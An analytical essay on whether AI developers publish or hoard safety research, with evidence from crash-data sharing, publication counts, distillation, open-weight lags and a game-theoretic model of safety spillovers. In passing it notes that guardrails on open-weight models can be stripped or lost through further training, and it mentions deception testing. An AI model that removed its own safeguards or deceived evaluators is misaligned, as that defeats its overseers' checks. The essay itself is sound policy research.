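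A developer can cite these reasons to hide commercial ones. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would share the result with its rivals in confidence. A developer worried that criminals will copy an attack can still privately warn other companies whose models are vulnerable. If it refuses, it is probably protecting its lead, unless it thinks those companies would leak or misuse the information.

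Much research stays private for more mundane reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a safety team could use to work on the next model, and researchers may think a series of small engineering improvements isn't worth a paper. The essay suggests that these reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. An Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

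These accounts come from a few people, some of them anonymous. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether research went unpublished because nobody had time to write it up or because a manager blocked it. Unpublished research and delays such as embargoes are therefore weak evidence of hoarding on their own.

### What makers of self-driving cars do with crash data

Makers of self-driving cars have faced a similar choice for longer. Sharing records of crashes and near-crashes would help all of them build safer cars, but companies rarely share more than the law requires. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in the industry during 2023 for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025).

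All twelve interviewees saw the benefits of sharing. One called it "crazy" how many test cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that competition is the real obstacle. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset, and one described the data as "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. They did not consider privacy a serious obstacle, since most already blurred people's faces.

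They also worried about what the data would reveal, because a collection of crash records shows which events a company considers dangerous, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its cars still fail and who might be legally responsible. One engineer's team had worked out that a person lying on the ground is a useful sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. A rival could learn this just by seeing how the team had selected its data. Preparing the data is also expensive, and one company employed 600 to 700 people to label it.

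The study is evidence against the idea that companies will share safety knowledge simply because everyone would benefit. But the self-driving car industry doesn't match the conditions assumed in the argument for sharing. When a car crashes, the public knows which company to blame. Safety is also much of what the customer is buying, because a self-driving car that keeps crashing doesn't work. Crash data is therefore both a safety result and a capability advance. The study shows what companies do when safety is visible and helps sell the product, so it offers little guidance on whether AI developers would share a method that prevents a rare catastrophe.

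Volvo let other carmakers use its patented seat belt freely, and the belt has reportedly saved millions of lives. Volvo could share the design without revealing how its engines worked, whereas a company that shares crash data from self-driving cars reveals a good deal about its driving software. Companies may find it easier to share safety results that they can separate from the rest of the product.

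Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. The researchers found the participants through personal contacts and heard only Western views. People who agree to discuss confidential work may also be more open than their colleagues, so the study could understate the industry's secrecy.

Even if one company released its data, others might ignore it. None of the twelve reported using outside crash data to design their cars. Some were more interested in what they called untrusted collaborations, in which companies train a common model on their own data without showing that data to one another.

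### How automation changes the motives

Agents can draft a paper, tidy the code and describe the experiments that failed, so writing up research takes developers much less time. If lack of time is the main reason safety research stays private, developers that use agents should start to publish a larger share of it. If they don't, the commercial explanations will look more plausible.

People would still have to check the results. If a researcher spent one hour checking each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study, it would take 40 working weeks. A developer would also need to check each release for secrets, and automated research may contain more of them than an ordinary paper does. A full record of an agent's work could reveal how capable an unreleased model is, how much computing power the developer gives it, which internal tools it uses and which failures worry the developer.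 The car companies feared that their data would expose similar secrets.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that disclosing computing power could also lead competitors to speed up their own work if they notice a developer giving much more of it to internal AI research.

A developer can avoid most of this by having its agents work on small open models with tools built for release. Anthropic did so in its main experiments, and could publish the code without exposing its production systems. But a method found on small models may not work on large ones, as happened in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. The results most useful to another frontier developer may come from the experiments with the most sensitive records. Anthropic has shared its search software so that each developer can run it privately, much as the car engineers proposed to share a model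 without sharing data.

Automation also shortens the advantage of keeping a method secret. If a rival's agents can find the same method in two days, a developer gains almost nothing by hiding it. It also can't count on a long lead when the rules tighten, unless finding the method takes a long search on a frontier model or a test that nobody else has. But publishing a method that rivals could easily find themselves does them little good, so automation weakens the reasons for sharing as well as the reasons for secrecy.

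Developers should find it harder to hide embarrassing findings, because outsiders can use AI agents to test any public model. A developer that expects a rival or a journalist to find a flaw soon may prefer to announce it first. But the same tests will make it easier for customers to see differences in safety, which gives developers a new reason to keep their best safety methods secret.

### When each case holds

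The choice can be written as a comparison. A developer that cares only about its own interests gains by publishing a safety result if

*p* × (*L* − *G*) > *A* + *C*.

Here *p* is how much publication reduces the chance of a serious failure at a rival, *L* is the harm the failure would do to the developer, and *G* is the business the developer would then win from the rival. *A* is the sales advantage the developer gives up by sharing the method. *C* is the cost of writing, checking and revealing the work, minus any credit the developer earns for publishing it.

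Suppose publishing a method for preventing a rare disaster would lower the chance of that disaster at a rival by half a percentage point. If the disaster would cost the developer $20 billion but bring it $2 billion of new business, publication is worth 0.005 × $18 billion, or $90 million. If *A* is $10 million and *C* is $5 million, the developer should publish.

Now suppose a method that stops a model inventing facts would lower the chance of a serious scandal at the rival by 20 percentage points. The scandal would cost the developer $50 million in lost trust but bring it $200 million of new business, a net gain of $150 million. Sharing the method would therefore lose the developer an expected $30 million (0.2 × $150 million), before counting the lost sales advantage. The developer should keep this method secret, even though sharing it would make AI safer.

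These figures are invented, but they illustrate when each case applies. Developers have the most reason to share a safety result when the failure it addresses would be disastrous for everyone, customers cannot see the improvement, and the result reveals little about the developer's systems. They have the most reason to keep it secret when customers can compare products and will switch after a failure, or when a new rule is about to reward the first developer to comply.

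Sharing a safety result also makes sense only if a rival is likely enough to use it. If there is only a one in ten chance that the rival adopts the method against disasters, the value of publishing it falls from $90 million to $9 million, which is less than the $15 million cost. Lowering a method's alignment tax makes rivals more likely to adopt it, so it can also give the owner a reason to publish.

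## What the record shows about how safety and capability knowledge spread

If developers gain more from sharing safety results than from sharing capability advances, they should publish a larger fraction of their safety research than of their capability research. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because developers rarely reveal how much research they keep private. But outsiders can count what developers publish and measure how quickly rivals catch up in capability.

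### Safety's share of published papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share of the authors. On this count, about 16 percent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'.

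Their definition of safety is broad. They started with every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "testing". They then used an OpenAI model to identify which papers were really about safety, and dropped about two-thirds. The remaining papers cover anything that reduces harm or makes a model more reliable, before or after its release, including work on bias in hiring and some performance testing.

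Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted only technical research that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They sorted the papers by hand and found 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Only one was about building misaligned models on purpose to study them, and none was about controlling a model that its developer does not trust.

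Training on human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful, so these companies published most about a kind of safety work that customers notice. The economic argument predicts that they would guard such work more closely than other safety work. But they may have published more about it because they did much more of it than of any other kind.

A more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A Google model estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. According to the study, a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. Anthropic's share may also have fallen because its product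 teams write more posts, even if it does as much safety research as before.

None of these counts shows what fraction of its safety research a developer publishes. Suppose 16 of a developer's 100 papers are about safety and the other 84 are about capabilities. If it completed 32 safety projects and 840 capability projects, it published half of its safety work and a tenth of its capability work. If it completed 160 safety projects and 168 capability projects, those fractions are reversed.

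### How much startups publish

Some developers publish very little research of any kind. In July 2026, Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis released a study of 317 AI startups, each valued at more than $1 billion. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of them had never led a research paper. Sixteen companies produced about 60 percent of the papers, and OpenAI received 39 percent of the citations.

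The researchers credited a company with a paper or preprint only if one of its employees was the first or last author. Grasso (2026) points out in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano richerche* that many startups announce their results in blog posts and technical reports instead. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on its own website, so this count could miss much of it. Most of the 317 companies don't build frontier models, and the figures cover research on every subject.

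Strauss and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic with older technology companies. After adjusting for authorship, they credit Google DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI and Microsoft with 369, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. They collected papers from the two startups' websites, so self-publishing does not fully explain the difference. But they did not adjust for the number of researchers at each company, and both startups were small for much of the period.

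### Embargoes and missing details

AI companies became more secretive after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes leading companies asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Strauss and colleagues found some sign of a general fall in publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind.

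In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others that contained sensitive information about the company's Gemini models or made Gemini look bad next to its competitors.

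The restrictions apparently affected safety research as well. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the research Google DeepMind held back included work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions that its author knows safety researchers at the company who seem to find it harder than others do to get permission to publish. These insider accounts don't show whether managers delayed safety papers more or less often than capability papers.

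Developers have also tried to control what others publish about their models. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could release because they worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

A published paper may also leave out what a rival would need. Researchers at Stanford and three other universities score companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, including the training data, the computing power and the steps taken to reduce risk. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Part of the fall may be due to new criteria and to four newly added companies, which all scored in the bottom half. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and published no technical report for its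 Llama 4 model.

Developers across the industry disclose little about their training data and computing power. This secrecy protects capability advances, but it also makes safety methods harder to reuse, because a method's effect can depend on the rest of a model's training, as Baines and colleagues found.

Companies that sell AI agents disclose even less about safety. A team led by the University of Cambridge examined 30 leading agents using information available up to the end of 2025. Developers had released no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and 23 had no results from outside testers. The developers were much more open about what their agents could do, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

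The survey's findings may not show that capability knowledge spreads more freely than safety knowledge, because a list of an agent's abilities is mostly advertising. A rival can learn from it what is possible, but not how to build it. When a safety report is missing, however, a rival loses a possible warning about a flaw that its own agent might share. The survey also covers many companies that build on someone else's model and may do little safety research of their own.

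### Distillation

A capability can reach rivals even if its owner publishes nothing. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can copy that as well. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its training data.

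Developers often distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's models. In July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its criticism of Chinese companies for alleged illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported.

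Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a Reuters report from November. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

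American developers have little legal protection against distillation. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, so they accuse distillers of breaking their terms of service, @IT reports. They can also make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and some developers hide their models' reasoning. Hiding the reasoning hurts safety because outside researchers can no longer check it for signs of deception.

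### Departing staff and visible products

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. Confidentiality agreements limit what they may pass on, but the researchers still remember which experiments failed. This applies equally to safety and capability research, so staff movement should spread both. How much of each spreads depends on which researchers leave and what their new employers ask them to do.

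However, contracts can discourage researchers from telling the public about safety problems. Some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain found that their contracts barred them from ever criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. In October 2026, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since removed the lifelong part of the clause for new employees, but existing contracts are unchanged. British law also protects some public-interest disclosures, but one employee feared that the clause would still silence colleagues.

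Rivals can also learn from a product by using it. When a developer releases a model that can do something new, competitors know the problem is solvable and worth spending money on. They learn less from a safety improvement that users cannot see, because they may not realise there is anything to copy.

### How far open-weight models trail

Some developers release the weights of their models, so anyone can download, run or modify them. The time these open-weight models take to match the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how quickly capability spreads.

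Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, according to the latest estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. No open-weight model had done better by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

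Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October Epoch's researchers put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Public benchmarks may also overstate the performance of open-weight models, because developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and reports a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Three months is therefore probably near the lower end of the range. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

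A downloadable model can still be hard to run. Mozilla's set-up for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by the non-profit. That rules out most individuals and universities, but not a rival developer, which has far more chips.

The lag measures how long it takes to catch up by any means, including a developer's own research. A company that never distilled a rival's model or hired its staff could still be only three months behind. The November article in Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to about nine months, from between three and six, if distillation becomes harder and American export controls keep restricting access to chips. On that forecast, distillation and imported chips together shorten the gap by roughly three to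 six months. Raschka's figure from December does not yet show the gap widening, at least for the best Chinese model.

When open-weight developers are only a few months behind Google DeepMind, they may match a new model before the company publishes a capability paper it has held back for six months. If it holds back a safety paper for as long, those developers may have an equally capable model for two or three months before they can read how to make it safer.

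Open-weight models also help spread safety results, because outsiders can study a model's internals only if they have its weights. This benefit could shrink if developers become less open. Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, according to @IT. OpenAI, however, has released open-weight models again.

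### Safety methods that rivals have adopted

Several developers have said in their technical reports that they used a rival's safety research. One of the clearest examples is constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. In this method, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, so people don't have to label every answer.

A year later, Google's report on its first Gemini models described a safety procedure loosely inspired by constitutional AI, with passages from Google's content policies as the principles. Google said its overall procedure fixed most of the harmful text responses it had identified, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. DeepSeek also used constitutional AI for V3, released in December 2024. In its report, DeepSeek credits the method with better results in subjective evaluations, which is closer to a gain in quality than in safety.

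Developers have reused data too. In 2023, Meta trained the model that scored Llama 2's answers for safety partly on Anthropic's published comparisons of harmful and harmless replies.

The most widely adopted safety method is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, as Delaney and colleagues note, but it also made chatbots more useful. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to adopt it whether or not they cared about safety.

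These cases suggest that rivals adopt safety methods when the alignment tax is very low or negative, but they are weaker evidence about methods that reduce performance. They also come from the developers' own reports, so they leave out any company that used a rival's method without saying so or tried one and gave up. A report's date shows only that the developer had adopted the method by then, so these dates cannot be compared directly with the three-month lag in capability.

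Developers may copy safety policies as well. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that critics might call OpenAI's Preparedness Framework derivative of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In each document, the company sets out which safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. A rival can imitate such a policy without technical details, but it still has to find safeguards that work.

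The influence of testing tools on rival developers is harder to judge. Outside researchers have used Anthropic's Petri, for example, but a tool can be public, popular with researchers and easy to run without affecting a rival's decisions. Stronger evidence would be a developer delaying a release or retraining a model because a rival's test revealed a problem.

Citations are also limited evidence that rival developers use each other's safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Other researchers evidently read this work, but a citation can come from a student who never trains a frontier model or from a critic who thinks the method fails.

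### Whether safeguards spread with capability

A developer that distils a rival's model chooses which answers to copy. If it mainly wants a model that is better at programming, it will ask programming questions, and the answers will contain few refusals of dangerous requests. It can also delete those refusals before training. The new model may pick up some of the original's honesty or politeness from ordinary answers, but its training data won't show how the original behaves in situations the questions didn't cover.

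A company may use software separate from its model to block harmful questions and answers, and distillation cannot copy that software. Strauss and colleagues note that outside companies which connect to a model directly may not get all the protections in the developer's own app. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. A company that obtained a capability by distillation would therefore have to build much of this protection itself, with little published research to help.

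Anyone can also modify an open-weight model to remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Harmless further training can remove them by accident, as it did in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment.

Weaker restrictions are sometimes useful. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests. It then defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to @IT. A customer in that position would see the missing safeguard as an advantage, which gives open-weight developers a reason not to copy their rivals' stricter refusals.

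Safeguards spread more reliably when a company pays to use another developer's model. The University of Cambridge reports that almost all the non-Chinese agents in its survey run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If Anthropic makes Claude more honest, every agent built on the new version can benefit without its owner reading a paper. A new flaw could also affect hundreds of products at once. But most of these companies are customers, so this does little to make rival frontier models safer.

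### Comparing the two

Developers may well release a larger share of their safety research than of their capability research, though the publication counts cannot prove it. But capability knowledge can spread in more ways without the owner's consent. Rivals also have an obvious commercial reason to use a capability advance, whereas they may not adopt a published safety method if it makes their models worse.

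These differences can cancel out. Suppose developers release 60 percent of their safety results, rivals use 30 percent of what they release, and the methods keep 80 percent of their effect. The spillover rate *θ* for safety is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144. Suppose developers release only 20 percent of their capability advances, but rivals use 80 percent of those, and the advances keep 90 percent of their effect. The rate for capability is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9, also 0.144. In this invented example, capability spreads as readily as safety even though developers release three times as large a share of their safety results. If rivals also obtain some of the unpublished capability advances through distillation, capability spreads more readily than safety.

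The invented numbers can be replaced only if developers report how many safety and capability projects they finish each year and how many they publish, which they could do without revealing what the projects were about. They could also list the outside safety methods they tried on each new model, including those they rejected and why. This list would show how often a high alignment tax prevents adoption.

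Researchers could measure a safety lag much as Raschka measures the capability lag. They could choose a level of performance on a deception test, for example, and record when the first developer and each rival reached it. They would need to compare models of similar ability, since a weak model may pass only because it is unable to deceive anyone. They would also need to keep the test private so that developers could not train for it.

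An experiment could show more directly what distillation transfers. Researchers could train two copies of the same small model, one on a stronger model's answers and one on ordinary data, and test both for ability and safety. If the distilled copy gained 20 points in programming but became no better at refusing dangerous requests, capability would have spread without the safeguards. Varying the questions put to the stronger model would show whether developers could transfer the safeguards too, and how much programming ability they would have to give up to get them.

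## How spillovers change what each developer spends on safety

A developer that can use its rivals' safety research may keep doing as much of its own and become safer, or do less and save the money. Its choice depends on who suffers when a system fails and on whether customers pay for safety. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how. The model holds the developers' speed fixed, although a safer developer might also speed up.

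### A model of shared research

Each of *n* developers chooses how much safety research to do. Developer *i* does *sᵢ* units at a cost of *c* per unit. Its effective safety knowledge is

*Sᵢ* = *sᵢ* + *θ* × (its rivals' total research),

and its system carries a hazard of

*h* × exp(−*Sᵢ*),

where exp(−*Sᵢ*) is 2.718 to the power −*Sᵢ*. The hazard here is the rate of catastrophe summed over the whole period. Each unit of safety knowledge removes about 63 percent of the hazard that is left, so later units achieve less than earlier ones. Gan uses the same formula, and in that model's calibration a year of safety research adds about one unit.

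In the examples, *n* is 3, *h* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.1. Costs are in units of a developer's loss from a catastrophe, so a unit of research costs a tenth of that loss. A developer with no safety knowledge would have a hazard of 1.5, which means a 78 percent chance of catastrophe.

Each developer minimises its research cost plus its expected loss, taking its rivals' research as given. The model uses the hazard as the expected loss to keep the algebra short. This approximation is close for small risks (a hazard of 0.1 is a 9.5 percent chance) but too high for large ones. The results are symmetric Nash equilibria, in which all developers do the same amount of research.

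### When each developer counts only its own system

Some failures hurt only the developer responsible, for example through a lawsuit or a lost contract. A little more research then lowers the developer's hazard at a rate equal to the hazard that remains, because of the exponential formula. The developer keeps going until this benefit has fallen to the cost:

*h* × exp(−*Sᵢ*) = *c*.

The remaining hazard is therefore *c*, or 0.10, and the developer wants ln(*h*/*c*) = ln 15 = 2.71 units of safety knowledge. The spillover rate does not appear in this condition. It affects only how much of the 2.71 units each developer has to produce:

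*s* = ln(*h*/*c*) / (1 + (*n* − 1)*θ*).

With no spillovers, each developer does 2.71 units of research. At a spillover rate of 0.5 each does 1.35, and at a rate of 1 each does 0.90. The hazard is 0.10 in all three cases, so free-riding cancels the whole safety gain from spillovers. The developers still benefit because they spend less on research, two-thirds less at a rate of 1.

The result holds for any formula with diminishing returns, not just the exponential one. A developer stops adding knowledge when the next unit is no longer worth *c*, regardless of where the earlier units came from.

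Complete free-riding depends on every unit of research costing the same. A developer that hires the best researchers first pays more for each further unit. Suppose the cost of the next unit rises in proportion to the research already done, and reaches 0.1 at 2.71 units. Full sharing then reduces each developer's research to 1.18 units but lowers the hazard from 0.10 to 0.044, because research costs less per unit when each developer does less of it. Automation could remove this benefit. A developer with enough chips can run the hundredth copy of an agent for about the same price as the first, which brings its cost per unit closer to the constant *c* that makes free-riding complete.

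### When a catastrophe harms every developer

A large enough catastrophe would harm all the developers, whichever of them caused it. Suppose each developer faces the average of the *n* hazards. Gan similarly assumes that a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake, and that each system contributes one *n*th of the industry's hazard.

Without sharing, a developer pays for all of its research, but its own system accounts for only a third of the average. It stops when a third of its hazard equals *c*, which leaves a hazard of 0.30. With sharing, its research also lowers the hazard of each rival's system, at *θ* times the rate, and it now cares about those systems too. The condition becomes

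*h* × exp(−*S*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*θ*) / *n* = *c*,

so the remaining hazard is

*nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*θ*).

As the spillover rate rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the hazard falls by two-thirds, from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.10. Research per developer also falls, from 1.61 units to 1.15 to 0.90, so a regulator who watched only safety budgets would wrongly conclude that the developers were becoming careless.

Free-riding is still costly. If each developer kept doing 1.61 units, full sharing would bring the hazard down to 0.012 instead of 0.10.

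Sharing can increase research when research is expensive. At a unit cost of 0.3, each developer does 0.51 units of research without spillovers and 0.60 units at a spillover rate of 0.5. When safety knowledge is below one unit, the chance to also protect rivals' systems increases a developer's research more than free-riding reduces it.

The three developers would do better if they chose their research together, because they would then count the benefit to all of them. The hazard would be *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*θ*), or 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 at the three spillover rates. The equilibrium hazard is *n* times as high at every rate, so even with full sharing the developers face three times the risk they would choose jointly. The public would presumably want even less risk, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no part of an AI company.

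Sharing becomes more valuable as the number of developers grows. With no spillovers, the hazard is 0.50 for five developers, because each counts only a fifth of the benefit of its research. With full sharing, the hazard stays at 0.10 however many developers there are. A spillover rate of 0.2 gives a hazard of 0.21 for three developers and 0.28 for five, and at that rate the hazard never exceeds *c*/*θ*, or 0.50, however many more enter. These figures leave out changes in speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms also moves resources from safety to speed.

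Hazards might add up instead of averaging, since each new system is another way for things to go wrong. If each developer suffers the sum of the hazards, it does more research, and the total hazard is still 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

### When customers reward the safer developer

Now suppose customers can also see which developer is safer. Each developer gains *m* for every unit by which its safety knowledge exceeds its rivals' average, and loses *m* for every unit by which it falls short.

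A unit of research adds 1 to the developer's own safety knowledge and *θ* to each rival's, so its lead grows by 1 − *θ*. The reward for that lead pays part of the research bill, and the net cost of a unit falls from *c* to *c* − *m*(1 − *θ*). Putting this into the previous formula gives a remaining hazard of

*n*(*c* − *m*(1 − *θ*)) / (1 + (*n* − 1)*θ*).

If *m* is 0.08, the hazard is 0.06 with no spillovers, 0.09 at a spillover rate of 0.5 and 0.10 with full sharing. Sharing raises the hazard in this case because no developer can get ahead by doing research that its rivals receive at once, so each developer's research falls from 3.22 units to 0.90.

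Full sharing leaves a hazard of *c*, and no sharing leaves *n*(*c* − *m*). Full sharing is therefore safer only if *c* is less than *n*(*c* − *m*), which means

*m* < *c*(1 − 1/*n*).

With three developers, the threshold for *m* is 0.067. Raising the spillover rate always lowers the hazard when *m* is below the threshold and always raises it when *m* is above, so partial sharing is never the safest choice. At *m* = 0.05, for example, the hazard falls from 0.15 to 0.11 to 0.10 as the spillover rate rises.

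The formula fails if *m* reaches *c*. Without spillovers, research would then pay for itself no matter how much a developer had already done, so the developer would never stop. Real customers would eventually lose interest in further safety improvements, since few can tell an extremely safe model from a very safe one.

| | Hazard, *θ* = 0 | Hazard, *θ* = 0.5 | Hazard, *θ* = 1 | Cost, *θ* = 0 | Cost, *θ* = 0.5 | Cost, *θ* = 1 |
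|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts only its own system | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Catastrophe harms all | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Catastrophe harms all, customers reward safety (*m* = 0.08) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Catastrophe harms all, developers choose jointly | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The cost columns show each developer's research spending plus its expected loss. When customers reward safety, full sharing halves this cost, from 0.38 to 0.19, even though the hazard rises. Without sharing, the developers spend heavily to compete on safety, but in equilibrium none of them gains a lead. An agreement to share everything could therefore benefit the developers while exposing the public to more risk.

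Tsoy finds similar overspending among firms that compete using AI from a single provider, with competition generally pushing them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its safety training helps all the firms at once and it does not collect the whole benefit. Tsoy models everyday errors, such as bad advice, where customers and courts can see who is at fault.

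Sharing is even worse for errors like those. If a failure harms only the developer responsible and customers reward safety, the remaining hazard is *c* − *m*(1 − *θ*), and full sharing raises it from 0.02 to 0.10. Any positive reward then makes sharing harmful. For a rare catastrophe that customers cannot foresee, *m* is close to zero and sharing helps. Developers also have the most reason to publish results about such catastrophes, so in this respect their private incentives are consistent with public safety.

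### Cheaper research

Automation lowers the cost of research, *c*, and when customers do not reward safety, the hazard falls in proportion. Suppose research becomes ten times cheaper and a catastrophe would harm everyone. The hazard then falls from 0.30 to 0.03 with no spillovers, and from 0.10 to 0.01 with full sharing. Without spillovers, each developer increases its research from 1.61 units to 3.91 but spends about three-quarters less on it, so a developer can again become much safer while its safety budget shrinks.

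Full sharing among three developers lowers the hazard exactly as much as cutting the cost of research to a third. A tenfold fall in costs therefore lowers the hazard more than full sharing does. After such a fall, sharing still removes two-thirds of the remaining hazard, but that is a reduction of 0.02 instead of 0.20.

Agents have so far cut the cost of finding methods more than the cost of validating them. If validation makes up half of *c*, making the search free would only halve the hazard. Automated research may also be repetitive, but the formula for *S* counts all of rivals' results as new to the developer that receives them. If half of them repeat what its own agents have already found, a spillover rate of 0.5 is effectively 0.25, and the hazard in the shared-catastrophe case is 0.20 instead of 0.15.

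Cheaper research can also turn sharing from a benefit into a harm, because the threshold for the customer reward *m* falls along with the unit cost *c*. When *m* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1, the reward is below the threshold of 0.067, and full sharing lowers the hazard from 0.15 to 0.10. If *c* falls to 0.06, the threshold falls to 0.04, which is below the reward, and full sharing raises the hazard from 0.03 to 0.06. With or without sharing, the hazard is still lower than it was at the higher unit cost.

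This reversal happens only if the reward holds up while costs fall. If every developer becomes much safer, customers may stop noticing the differences between them, and *m* will fall too. If it falls in proportion to *c*, sharing will be as helpful or as harmful as it was before.

### Who pays for a public good

Economists use similar models to predict who will pay for a public good when nobody has to. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian show in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) that such a model has exactly one Nash equilibrium under very weak assumptions. A small transfer of wealth from one contributor to another does not change the total amount of the good, because the recipient's increased giving offsets the other contributor's reduction. Larger transfers can change the total by changing who contributes.

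Safety research fits this description when the spillover rate is 1, because each unit then helps every developer equally, no matter who did it. But here every unit costs the same, so the model determines only the total, 2.71 units, which developers could divide equally or in many other ways.

Small differences between developers can then matter a great deal. If one developer's unit cost is 0.08 and the others' is 0.10, the cheapest developer does 2.93 units and the others do nothing, because the hazard is already so low that reducing it further isn't worth paying for. Blomquist and colleagues discuss states that might be what economists call a privileged group, with enough resources and enough to gain to supply a public good whether or not others help. Great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way. A developer that does the most safety research and publishes all of it may therefore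 be acting in its own interest, even if its rivals contribute nothing.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also study how far government provision crowds out private contributions. In the model of AI developers, the crowding out is complete. Suppose a catastrophe would harm all the developers, the spillover rate is 0.5, and a public institute releases one unit of research that works for everyone. Each developer still wants 2.30 units of safety knowledge, so it cuts its own research from 1.15 units to 0.65, and the hazard stays at 0.15. The hazard would fall only if the institute released more than 2.30 units, because the developers would keep cutting their own research until they were doing none.

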